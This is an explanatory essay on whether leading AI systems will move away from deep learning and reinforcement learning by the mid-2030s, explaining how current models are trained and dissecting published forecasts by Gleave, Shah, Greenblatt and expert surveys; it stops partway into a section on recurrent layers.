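# Will AI research move away from deep learning and reinforcement learning within ten years?

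## What would count as moving away from deep learning and reinforcement learning

Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. Since about 2012, most advances in artificial intelligence (AI) have come from it, often together with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns by trial and error to get more reward. Forecasters disagree about whether another approach will displace these methods by the mid-2030s. Some of that disagreement is about evidence, but much of it arises because people use the same term for different events. Someone who predicts a "new paradigm" may mean a new network design or the end of neural networks as the basis of AI. Telling these predictions apart requires knowing roughly how current methods work.

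### Neural networks, gradient descent and reinforcement learning

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple units, which researchers call neurons because they loosely resemble nerve cells. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, puts the sum through a simple non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer. The weights hold what the network has learned, including features that no programmer wrote by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of an image network whose first layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into patterns such as faces.

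Training is what sets the weights. The network makes a prediction, and a formula measures how wrong the prediction was. Gradient descent then asks of every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower that error, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

new weight = old weight − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here L is the error, ∂L/∂w is the slope of the error with respect to that weight, and η (the learning rate) sets the size of the step. For example, a weight of 0.50 with a slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01 becomes 0.48. An algorithm called backpropagation finds the slopes for all the weights in one backward pass through the layers, which makes the procedure practical for networks with billions of weights.

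In reinforcement learning (RL), a system acts, receives a score, and learns from the scores what to do more often, without a correct answer to copy. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) defines the goal for a language model as maximizing J(θ) = E[r(o)], where θ is the network's weights, o is an output the network produces in reply to a question, r(o) is the reward for that output, and E is the average over questions and outputs. In one common procedure, the network answers the same question several times, and gradient descent adjusts its weights to make the answers that scored above the group's average more probable. This kind of RL is therefore also deep learning. But RL in general does not need a network, since a program learning a small board game can keep its estimates in a table.

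Networks also differ in architecture, meaning the way their units connect. Most leading general-purpose models use the transformer, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The dominant systems before it were recurrent or convolutional networks. A recurrent network processes a sentence one word at a time and carries a running summary forward, so it can't process the fiftieth word until it has processed the forty-ninth. The transformer replaces recurrence with attention. For each word, it calculates how relevant the other words are and mixes in their information accordingly. In "the keys to the cabinet are missing", attention can link "are" directly to "keys". Without recurrence, training can process all the words of a text at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. On English-to-German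 translation, the transformer beat the best earlier results by more than 2 points of BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, after much less training. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so a text ten times as long requires a hundred times as many comparisons.

### How developers make a language model in 2026

A large language model (LLM) starts as a transformer with random weights and learns to predict text. It reads a passage and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.25 gives an error of 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69.

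Few developers publish their whole training sequence. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) does so for a family of six models, the largest of which has about 379 billion parameters. The team first trained that model to predict the next token across 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing, which took most of the computation. They then continued this training on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data. Next, they used RL to train five separate copies, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions (which included knowing when to abstain). Each copy acted in an environment such as a search engine or a simulated user, a program called a verifier scored the outcome, and training made successful behaviour more likely. The team merged the five copies by combining their weights and finished with a round of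 supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked demonstrations. RL took about 4.7 of the 13.3 days spent on these later stages.

A verifier works when an answer can be checked, as in mathematics or code. For qualities such as helpfulness, developers use human ratings. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its prediction becomes the reward. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes pre-training followed by "rigorous post-training", with crowd workers supplying preference selections. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) puts the model's text data at more than 10 trillion tokens and lists preference data among the data used for reinforcement learning.

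OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its flagship model of September 2026, attributes the model to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Open and closed developers therefore describe the same broad approach, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the public knows little about how companies build the most advanced models.

### Three sizes of change

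A change of architecture, the smallest of the three, introduces a new network design, such as a successor to the transformer, that developers still train by gradient descent. A change of learning method keeps deep learning but gives it a new main source or goal of learning, as when a system learns mostly from its own experience instead of from predicting text. A departure from deep learning means that the leading systems no longer depend mainly on many-layered networks trained by gradient descent.

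Much progress does not reach even the first of these. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports a compressed form of attention, new connections between layers and a different optimizer (the rule that turns slopes into steps). On a million tokens of text, the larger V4 model needs 27% of its predecessor's computation per token and 10% of its memory for storing earlier text. The developers still say that they retain the transformer, which seems right because attention still relates one token to another. A follow-up model changed less. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes essentially all of its gains in post-training, the stages after text prediction, to better data and practice environments under "a fixed and unremarkable optimization procedure".

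The second definition depends on how "main" is measured, because RL is already part of training. By share of computation, text prediction was still the main source of learning for K2-Horizon. It may not be by share of recent gains, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Some proposals are borderline. *RLP* (2025) adds a reward for reasoning before prediction to pre-training, while acknowledging that next-token prediction remains dominant at that stage. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* has the network predict a whole segment of text and rewards it based on a comparison with the original. Both methods use RL at an earlier stage, but they still train on written text, so neither amounts to learning from experience in the world.

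Five cases show how the scale works.

| Case | Place on the scale |
|---|---|
| A recurrent design replaces the transformer | Change of architecture |
| A world model (a network that predicts how a scene will develop) learns from video and takes over from LLMs | Change of learning method |
| A language model works with a proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a proof | None of the three: a hybrid system that still depends mainly on the network |
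| Evolutionary search, which varies programs and keeps the best, produces the leading systems | Departure, unless those programs are themselves mainly deep networks |
| Networks learn by a brain-inspired rule without gradient descent | Departure, even if they have many layers |

The last row is open to dispute. Someone who defines deep learning only by its layers would see no fundamental change, and such a system would count as a continuation in a forecast about "neural networks". The hybrid in the third row could also become a departure if the symbolic part did most of the problem-solving and the network only translated requests for it.

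"Paradigm" is a much looser word than any of these. In *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research*, a white paper for the Computing Community Consortium, Jensen, Danks and colleagues (2025) describe six candidates for the next paradigm: neuro-symbolic, neuromorphic, embodied, multi-agent, human-centered and quantum AI. They ask that each candidate be possible, "but not necessarily likely", and that it specify means as well as ends. Several of the six could arrive without replacing deep learning. Their multi-agent systems may consist of a planner, a coder and a critic, each fine-tuned for its role, and fine-tuning is ordinary deep learning. Neuro-symbolic AI joins neural networks to logic, and some of the work they describe aims at hybrids that gradient-based methods can train end to end. Neuromorphic computing builds hardware that imitates neurons, but hardware alone doesn't determine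 how a system learns. A prediction that AI will have a new paradigm by 2036 could therefore come true without research moving away from deep learning.

### Three questions that people run together

Even if people agree on how large a change would count, a forecast could be about what most researchers work on, what the strongest systems use, or whether current methods are enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work. Evidence about one of these is often weak evidence about another.

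Papers, grants and job advertisements show what researchers work on, but the strongest systems may be built differently. Training one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and few universities can spend that. Academic researchers might turn in large numbers to cheaper or stranger ideas while companies kept using transformers. Conference papers in 2036 would then suggest that the field had moved on, even though the leading products had not.

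The step from the first question to the third is no safer. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019), Gleave, then a doctoral student at Berkeley working on AI safety, said that researchers' concentration on current techniques was not particularly strong evidence that those techniques would lead to AGI. Many researchers are not aiming at AGI and can get useful applications without it, he argued, and the field follows fashions. (It has had several dominant methods before this one.)

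The answer to the second question doesn't settle the third, because current methods could dominate through 2036 without reaching AGI, or reach AGI and then be replaced. In the first case, LLMs might never learn reliably from a handful of examples, and AGI, on any demanding definition, might still be missing in 2036. LLMs could still write most of the world's software by then, with no rival method doing it better. In the second case, a transformer trained with text prediction and RL might reach AGI in 2031, and copies of it, set to work on AI research, might find a learning rule far more efficient than gradient descent. The leading systems could be using that rule by 2036.

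The answer to the third question also depends on what "current methods" means. Gleave gave 10–20% to AGI arriving through small variants of the techniques of 2019. He gave 40–50% to a wider proposition, that a typical AI researcher of the day could read and understand a thesis describing AGI without too much work. This wider class allowed for completely different algorithms, possibly without gradient descent, and excluded only deep theoretical insight on the scale of a new field of mathematics. He gave the remaining 50% or so to something radically different. The 20 to 40 percentage points between the narrow and wide classes cover new architectures, new learning methods and outright departures from deep learning, so his answers don't yield a single probability that AGI will need a departure. If "radically different" means a departure, that probability could range from about half, if everything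 between the two classes still used deep learning, to 80–90%, if none of it did. His estimates also have no dates, so they can't be used to predict what the leading systems will use in any given year.

### Leaving either, or leaving both

"Deep learning and reinforcement learning" joins two claims, and its negation is ambiguous. The leading systems might stop depending on at least one of the two, or on both. Leaving either one is always at least as likely as leaving both, because every future in which both go is also a future in which one goes. If A is the end of dependence on deep learning and B the end of dependence on RL, then

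P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

As an illustration, a forecaster might give A a 10% chance and B a 20% chance. The chance of leaving at least one would then be between 20% and 30%, and the chance of leaving both between 0% and 10%. If the two events were independent, these chances would be 28% and 2%, so the same beliefs would give an answer fourteen times as large under one reading as under the other.

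Moving away from deep learning and moving away from RL are probably not independent. Developers now apply RL to language models by adjusting a deep network, so abandoning deep learning would end that version of RL, though a successor might well keep the idea of learning from reward. The field could also drop RL alone. Developers already use distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another's outputs, and *DeepSeek-V4* uses it to combine several specialised models into one, but those models were first trained with RL. Distillation needs a teacher that already has the skill, so it cannot by itself improve on the best models, and a field without RL would need another way to do so. If it found one, the leading systems would still be deep networks trained by gradient descent, and a forecast of "a move away from deep learning and RL" would be right if dropping either one counts and wrong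 if the field must drop both.

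## The published estimates and what each is a probability of

The best-known estimates on this subject are about AGI, and they bear only indirectly on what the leading systems will use in 2036. Adam Gleave, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, gave some of them in an interview in August 2019. Rohin Shah, another Berkeley doctoral student, had given others three weeks earlier, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019). Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at the nonprofit Redwood Research, gave several more in 2025, in reply to an essay about how suddenly superintelligence might arrive.

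The remaining estimates come from surveys. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025) includes a survey with 475 respondents. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who answer forecasting questions every month. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports when the same panel expects AGI.

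| Forecaster | Date | Proposition | Condition | Horizon | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave, to AI Impacts | August 2019 | Small variants of current techniques give AGI | AGI arrives (implied) | None | 10–20% |
| Gleave | August 2019 | A typical researcher of 2019 could readily understand how AGI works | AGI arrives (implied) | None | 40–50% |
| Gleave | August 2019 | AGI comes from something radically different | AGI arrives (implied) | None | About 50% |
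| Shah, to AI Impacts | August 2019 | AGI arrives | None | Two decades | About 50% |
| Shah | August 2019 | AGI comes via essentially current techniques | AGI within two decades (probably) | Two decades | 30–40% |
| Greenblatt | 2025 | LLMs basically scale to AGI, or to full automation of AI research, and are the key paradigm | AGI before 2035 | 2035 | About 65% |
| Greenblatt | 2025 | Developers reach superintelligence basically by scaling LLMs | Not stated | None | About 30% |
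| Greenblatt | 2025 | A sudden advance worth at least two years of progress | None | Before AI fully automates AI research | About 10% |
| AAAI respondents | Published March 2025 | Scaling up current approaches is "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI | None | None | 76% of respondents |
| Average expert in Murphy and colleagues | 2025 | Panelists will say that AI progress has been "rapid" | None | 2030 | 23% |
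| Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | None | 2100 | 80% |
| Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | The year in which they first agree | It happens before 2100 | 2100 | 2050 (25% chance by 2039) |

None of these rows gives the probability that the leading systems will have stopped depending on deep learning by 2036. Greenblatt's 65% is the closest in date, but it is conditional on AGI having arrived. The 76% is a share of people, not a probability.

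### The two interviews of 2019

Gleave gave his lowest probability, 10–20%, to a claim he considered almost the same as saying that AI only needs more computation. He found it somewhat plausible that the algorithms of 2019 would do much better with 10,000 times as much computation. But he expected several problems to need a good deal of research in themselves: memory, transfer learning (using what a system learned on one task to do another), carrying a robot's skills over from simulation to the real world, and the enormous number of examples that networks needed. He thought progress in deep learning was slower than in 2012 and 2013. The most exciting results in RL at the time were programs that played the video games StarCraft and Dota. He attributed much of their success to very expensive scaling, which he didn't expect to carry over to far more complicated environments.

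Some of his evidence pointed the other way. He hadn't expected the fairly simple RL algorithm behind the Dota program to work on that game, and its success made him begin to think that progress might not need a deep insight. He also said that people often overlooked the role of money. OpenAI had just raised a billion dollars to build AGI, and DeepMind was spending heavily, though he expected another "AI winter" (a collapse in funding and interest) if AI didn't start to pay for itself. He thought current techniques were probably still the best bet available, though fairly unlikely to succeed.

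He said this nine months before OpenAI published GPT-3, the model that made large language models famous among researchers. A well-informed person could believe his numbers in 2019, but they are weak evidence of what he would answer now.

His middle category, AGI that a researcher of 2019 could readily understand, is also wider than it sounds. Gleave remarked that someone in the 1970s could plausibly have understood a thesis on deep RL. By that standard, deep learning was not a radical change from the AI of the 1970s. A successor that differs from deep learning as much as deep learning differs from expert systems, the hand-written rule programs of the 1980s, might therefore still count as readily understandable. So his 50% for "radically different" is the probability of a larger break than a move away from deep learning, and such a move could also happen within the other 50%.

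Shah put the probability of AGI within two decades, by August 2039, at about 50%, but was very uncertain. He described how it might come soon: developers would train a system on a huge variety of tasks, which would deal with the difficulty networks usually have outside their training data, and the system would learn the same useful features that people have learned. He considered gradient descent a simple and inefficient way to learn, and thought that for sophisticated learning it would have to produce a "mesa-optimizer", a trained network that itself searches for good solutions. He compared this process to evolution, a crude procedure that nevertheless produced humans who learn. He said he would expect AGI later if it turned out that evolution had built a lot of knowledge into newborn humans.

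Shah's 30–40% for "essentially current techniques" could mean two things. The more natural reading is that it assumes AGI within two decades. He would then have given 15–20% to AGI by 2039 through current techniques and 30–35% to AGI by then through something else, making current techniques the less likely route. But if the figure is the chance that AGI arrives by 2039 and comes from current techniques, the split is 30–40% for current techniques and 10–20% for something else, making current techniques clearly the more likely route.

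Taken at face value, Shah was about twice as confident in current techniques as Gleave, who worked at the same research centre and spoke in the same month. Their conditions differ, though. Gleave had no deadline, and AGI through small variants of existing methods would presumably come early if it came at all. Suppose that Gleave had put half of his probability for AGI's arrival before 2039 (he gave no such figure) and that every future in which small variants suffice fell in that half. His 10–20% would then become 20–40% once AGI by 2039 is assumed:

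P(current techniques | AGI by 2039) = 0.10/0.5 to 0.20/0.5 = 20% to 40%

This covers the whole of Shah's range. The two men may have disagreed about very little.

Shah now leads work on AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, and his more recent statements lean towards the current paradigm continuing. He is the lead author of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which assumes that this paradigm will remain the dominant way of making AI more capable "for the foreseeable future". The paper responds to the objection that a new paradigm will replace this one by arguing that larger inputs to present methods are likely to keep producing meaningful gains. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, speaking for himself and not for Google, Shah said he expected developers to do RL on tasks lasting perhaps a week or a month, but not a year. He was evidently picturing future systems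 that still learn by RL.

These statements don't support a new probability estimate, because a safety team may sensibly plan for the kind of system it is most likely to face while giving other kinds a 30% or 40% chance. The paper also defines the current paradigm broadly, mainly as the use of more computation and data for learning and search, though deep learning is central to its examples. Evolutionary search over programs uses both learning and search, so someone applying the core of that definition might call it a continuation of the paradigm, even though it would be a departure from deep learning.

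### Greenblatt's conditional numbers

Greenblatt defines the LLM route broadly in the 65% estimate. It includes RL on agentic tasks (tasks in which a system takes many steps on its own), as long as training starts from a language model and the approach still uses deep learning. A system that got most of its ability from experience could therefore qualify, although it might also count as a change of learning method. The remaining 35% covers everything else that could produce AGI before 2035, including a network that learns about the world from video, a brain-like design trained by gradient descent, or a system with no deep network.

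Greenblatt described the view as not very well considered and could imagine changing it substantially on reflection, though he found it hard to imagine going above 90% or below 30%. He felt even more confused about superintelligence, for which his figure was about 30%. If both figures assume AGI before 2035, the 35-percentage-point difference covers futures in which LLMs reach AGI but don't reach superintelligence by scaling. In some of those futures, AI systems might invent a better method and switch to it. In others, superintelligence might not arrive. Greenblatt didn't say how he would divide the 35 points between these two cases.

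Greenblatt's 10% covers both sudden paradigm shifts and sudden large steps in algorithms, which could happen entirely within deep learning, so it is not the probability of a new paradigm. To count, a step has to be worth at least two years of overall progress, which he put at perhaps a 400-fold increase in effective compute (a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computation). The probability rises to about 20% if the window runs until AI is far beyond human ability. He also argued that technologies usually appear first in a poor version and then improve. If a replacement for deep learning followed that pattern, it would take over gradually, and the 10% would not include it.

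To get from the 65% to an unconditional probability, one needs the chance of AGI before 2035. If that is 50%, the arithmetic is:

- AGI before 2035 through LLMs: 0.50 × 0.65 = 32.5%
- AGI before 2035 by another route: 0.50 × 0.35 = 17.5%
- No AGI before 2035: 50%

An unknown share of Greenblatt's 17.5%, possibly all of it, covers outcomes that still use deep learning, so the number sets no lower bound on the probability of a departure from deep learning. It sets no upper bound either, because deep learning could also be replaced in the other two branches. LLMs might reach AGI and later be replaced, or a better method might replace deep learning without being good enough to count as AGI.

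The table below shows two invented forecasters who both accept Greenblatt's 65% and the 50% chance of AGI. They differ only in how likely they think a departure is in each branch.

| Branch | Probability | Departure by 2036, first forecaster | Departure by 2036, second forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI before 2035 through LLMs | 32.5% | 5% | 25% |
| AGI before 2035 by another route | 17.5% | 20% | 70% |
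| No AGI before 2035 | 50% | 5% | 15% |
| Overall probability of a departure | | About 8% | About 28% |

The first forecaster would bet heavily on deep learning, and the second would take the possibility of a successor seriously when planning a career or a research budget. They can't tell from Greenblatt's estimate which of them is right.

The probability of the middle branch also depends on the assumed chance of AGI before 2035. If that chance is 20% instead of 50%, the branch's probability falls from 17.5% to 7%. If the chance of AGI stays at 50%, replacing Greenblatt's 65% with his outer limits of 30% and 90% gives the branch a range of 5% to 35%.

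The estimate also depends on the deadline. One person who replied to Greenblatt wanted to move it from 2035 to 2030 or 2032. They argued that by then growth in computing power must slow, because it will depend on building new chip factories, and developers will have run short of easily available text. If LLMs had not come close to automating AI research by then, this person would take that as strong evidence that progress needed a new paradigm. On that view, AGI is likely to come through LLMs if it arrives early and less likely to if it arrives later, so a single figure for "before 2035" averages over quite different situations.

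### What the surveys asked

In the AAAI survey, 76% of respondents said it was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. People often cite this as evidence that most researchers expect the present approach to fail, but the question was only about scaling, which makes it one of the narrower propositions in circulation. Someone who expects a transformer with a new kind of memory to reach AGI in 2031 could consistently answer "very unlikely", because the new memory would be more than scaling. The answers also don't correspond to fixed probabilities, since one person may call a 30% chance unlikely while another reserves the word for a 5% chance.

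About 67% of the survey's respondents gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research. About a fifth of all respondents were students. The survey therefore mainly covers people who don't build the largest models. Respondents could also choose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI (systems with a physical body). The figure on AGI may therefore rest on well under 475 answers, from people interested enough in the topic to choose it. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, so the answers predate most of the past two years of progress.

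A journalist's summary can broaden the claim further. According to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, the vast majority of AAAI members said that neural networks alone would not be enough for human-level intelligence. Doubt about scaling doesn't imply this, since a new network design is still a neural network. A separate survey question, on the minimum percentage of symbolic techniques (explicit rules and logic) that human-level reasoning would require, comes closer to supporting the claim. Of those who answered, 61.8% put the minimum at 50% or more.

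But it isn't obvious what to count when estimating a percentage of techniques. In a system where a network proposes proofs and a small program checks them, half of the components are symbolic, but nearly all of the computation is neural. The answers are good evidence that these researchers expected hybrid systems, but they don't show whether networks would still do most of the computation. Similarly, 75% of those who answered on embodiment considered it important for the future of AI research, but this doesn't imply a move away from deep learning, because robots can learn with deep networks. Artificial evolution is the one item here that is a plausible replacement for gradient descent, and only 35% of the same group agreed that it was a promising route to embodied AI.

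An older survey gives some reason for caution about relying on researchers' expectations about methods. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) is a recently posted copy of a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, when deep learning was starting to take off. Respondents could tick several approaches that might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Cognitive science came first with 47.9%. Artificial neural networks got 39.6%, slightly behind integrated cognitive architectures and algorithms from neuroscience, and 32.5% of respondents ticked methods that nobody yet knew. The groups of respondents differed significantly only on copying a whole brain in software, which was ticked by 46% of attendees at AGI conferences and none of the most-cited AI researchers. Human-level machine intelligence doesn't exist yet, so the question remains open,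 but the main advances of the next decade came from neural networks, which had ranked fourth.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks much more precise questions. For a system to count as AGI, more than half of the panelists must agree that it is commercially available and can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. This standard is demanding, and whether a system meets it depends partly on the judgement of the panelists at the time.

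The panel's median expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039. Multiplying the two gives roughly 20% for AGI by 2039, though the product of two medians need not be the median forecast for the combination. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, have a slightly earlier median year of 2047. On the panel's view, the 50% in the conversion above is therefore far too high, at least for AGI as the panel defines it.

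These dates may be too late. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that a model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The benchmark is small, and a reader of the post calculated that this score meant solving five of fifteen problems. The same page mentions earlier work in which experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks. If the panel is also too cautious about AGI, the chance of AGI before 2035 should be higher, which would enlarge the first two branches of the conversion without changing how either divides between deep learning and other methods.

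None of these forecasts is about a specific method, and forecasters with opposite beliefs about methods can give the same number. The panel found a similar problem in forecasts of company valuations and data centre construction, where some forecasters who expected growth cited a bubble and others cited AI agents that would let companies earn far more without hiring. A median of 2050 for AGI could come from someone who expects scaling to work slowly and steadily, or from someone who expects it to stall in 2029 and a different approach to arrive in the 2040s. Their predictions about the leading systems of 2036 would be very different. The panel's scenarios for 2030 have the same limitation. The average expert gives 28% to a plateau near current capabilities and 23% to rapid progress, but a plateau might lead researchers to look for alternatives, or it might leave deep learning dominant because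 nothing else is better.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes how forecasters disagree about whether present architectures suffice for AGI. One camp thinks AGI needs only the current approach at a large enough scale, with incremental improvements to architecture. The other position, which the review calls "plateau and insufficiency", covers a wide range of views that share little except the belief that scaling alone can't overcome the limits of current approaches. Both camps expect benchmark scores to keep rising, but they disagree about whether the improvements will carry over to genuinely new tasks and domains.

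Someone in the second camp can still expect deep learning to continue. Among the advances that AGI still needs, AI Frontiers, an online publication, distinguishes incremental "business-as-usual" research from "standard breakthroughs". A person might believe that scaling is not enough and that AGI needs several standard breakthroughs, but still expect every one of them to be a deep network.

### How much of the disagreement is about the world

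Estimates of the probability that current methods lead to AGI run from Gleave's 10–20% to Greenblatt's 65%, a gap of 50 percentage points from the middle of Gleave's range. Without changing his beliefs, Gleave raised his own estimate by 30 points, from about 15% to about 45%, by counting any method a researcher in 2019 could readily understand instead of only small variants of current methods.

This division is only approximate, because Greenblatt's class includes only systems built around LLMs, while Gleave's wider class would have included some systems that don't use gradient descent. The remaining 20 points also have to cover six years of evidence, during which LLMs went from a curiosity to the centre of the field, and Greenblatt's condition that AGI comes before 2035, which favours whatever method is already working. More than half of the spread in these numbers could therefore come from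 differences in the proposition being estimated, and most of the rest could come from the date and the condition, which leaves little that must be a disagreement about the same facts.

Experts hold very different views of how far AI will go, even when they answer identically worded questions. When Murphy and colleagues put such questions to their panel, 51% of the variation in the answers came from differences between forecasters, and 49% from the uncertainty that individual forecasters expressed about their own answers. A quarter of the experts gave more than an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. Another quarter gave less than 30%.

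But those questions were about capabilities and adoption. The estimates in the table barely address whether AI research will move away from deep learning by 2036, so they hardly conflict on it. Gleave could keep his 50% for something radically different, and Greenblatt his 65% for LLMs, even if both gave the same probability, say 10%, to a move away from deep learning by then. A public wager on whether transformer-like models will still lead language benchmarks at the start of 2027 has the specific date and subject that these estimates lack, but it concerns only a change of architecture.

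## The case that progress will stay incremental within deep learning

People who expect deep learning to last until 2036 differ in their views of the future, but they roughly agree that more computation and a stream of changes to existing methods will drive AI progress over the next decade, as they did over the last. Ryan Greenblatt thinks that if AGI comes before 2035, it will probably come through language models. Rohin Shah's team at Google DeepMind plans for the present paradigm because increasing its inputs is likely to keep producing gains. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts that AGI may need a new paradigm but argues that this hardly changes the forecast.

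### General methods and more computation

The best-known argument is historical. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use a lot of computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. He argued that the available computation hardly changes during a single research project, so adding expert knowledge looks like the only way to improve a system. Over a slightly longer period, though, computation becomes far cheaper, and a simpler method that can use it overtakes the expert one.

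Sutton gave four examples. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge. In computer vision, networks that learn their own features replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes. Sutton advised researchers to build in only methods for making discoveries, which for him meant search and learning, rather than what people have already discovered.

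Scaling laws turn part of this lesson into something developers can measure. They train a series of models, plot the error of each against the computation it used, and fit a curve, often of this form:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

In the formula L = E + AC^(−α), L is the prediction error and C is the computation. E is the error that no amount of computation removes, because text is partly unpredictable, and A and α are constants fitted to the data. Suppose E is 1.7, α is 0.05 and a model's error is 2.5, so that 0.8 of the error is removable. Ten times the computation multiplies that 0.8 by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which lowers the error to 2.41. A hundred times the computation lowers it to 2.34, which raises the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token from 8.2% to 9.7%. Halving the removable error would take about a million times the computation.

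Written out like this, scaling seems to bring little improvement for the computation it takes. Its defenders reply that most words are easy to predict, and that an average over all tokens hides how much of the remaining error falls on predictions that require knowledge or reasoning. The curve is also reliable enough for planning. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers use such curves to split computation between a larger model and more data. But the curve predicts only the average error, not which abilities will come with it.

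The Bitter Lesson has a similar gap. All four of Sutton's cases had a clear score that was easy to obtain, such as a game won or a word correctly transcribed. Running a company for a year has no such score, so methods that succeeded in his cases may not work there. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that general methods with more computation keep outperforming other approaches, but asks for what range of problems this holds. Sutton also chose his cases to illustrate the lesson, so they can't show how often the opposite happened.

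Sutton's lesson also doesn't favour deep learning in particular. The winning approach in chess used search and no learning. The statistical models that won in speech were hidden Markov models, which deep networks later displaced. A new method that made better use of computation than gradient descent would confirm the lesson while ending deep learning's lead, and Sutton has since become a critic of LLMs. His history is good evidence against a return to hand-written rules as the main basis of AI, but much weaker evidence that the leading method in 2036 will be a deep network.

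### Small improvements and one large one

Another argument for incremental progress is that the basic design of language models has changed little. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Sebastian Raschka compares GPT-2, from 2019, with DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4, from 2024–25, and finds them surprisingly similar in structure. Developers have changed how a model represents word order, how its attention units share memory, and which activation function it uses. Raschka asks whether these changes do more than polish the same foundations.

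Recent models still fit his description. *K2-Horizon* lists parts that date from 2017, 2020, 2021 and 2023, and adds three new components to improve capability and keep training stable. Its two largest models use a mixture of experts, a design in which the network has many sub-networks and runs only a few of them for each token.

Small changes can add up. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) introduces a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that runs 16 of its 896 experts at a time. The company reports that it scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, Kimi K2, and credits new attention layers, a new way of passing information between layers, sparser experts, and better data and training recipes. On the illustrative curve above, a 2.5-fold gain removes only 4.5% of the removable error. But the gain multiplies the effect of any extra computation the company buys, and two and a half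 generations of such gains would match the effect of about ten times the hardware. The figure is the developer's own, and it covers all the changes together, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

Reasoning models trained with RL brought a much larger advance, starting in 2024. OpenAI released o1 that September, and DeepSeek's R1 followed in January 2025. These models start as ordinary LLMs. RL on problems with checkable answers then teaches them to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Because a verifier scores the final answer, nobody has to write the steps by hand. Once trained, the model can use more computation on a harder problem by writing a longer chain.

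The method needs a capable model to start from. If a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts, ten attempts will include at least one success to reinforce 89% of the time. If it solves the problem in 0.1% of attempts, that falls to 1%. This helps explain why the step came after years of scaling up text prediction, and why it needed no new kind of network. R1 used 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that commentators attributed R1's low cost to its architecture, heavy use of RL, and clever engineering under American export controls.

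Reasoning models are probably the best recent evidence that progress will stay within deep learning, though they don't fit the word "incremental" very well. Alexander lists them alongside the transformer as landmark discoveries. They suggest that large steps can also happen within deep learning.

It is less certain how far this step will reach, because it depends on checking answers quickly. In 30 days a model can go through 8,640 rounds of a five-minute task but only one round of a month-long task. Running many copies in parallel gives more scores per round but doesn't make the rounds shorter. Developers may find ways to break long tasks into short ones that they can score. If they can't, further gains would need a different training method, which could still use deep networks.

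### Recurrent layers inside the transformer

People who expect progress to stay incremental also point out that developers keep incorporating rival designs into deep learning. The clearest example is the return of recurrence, which the transformer displaced in 2017.

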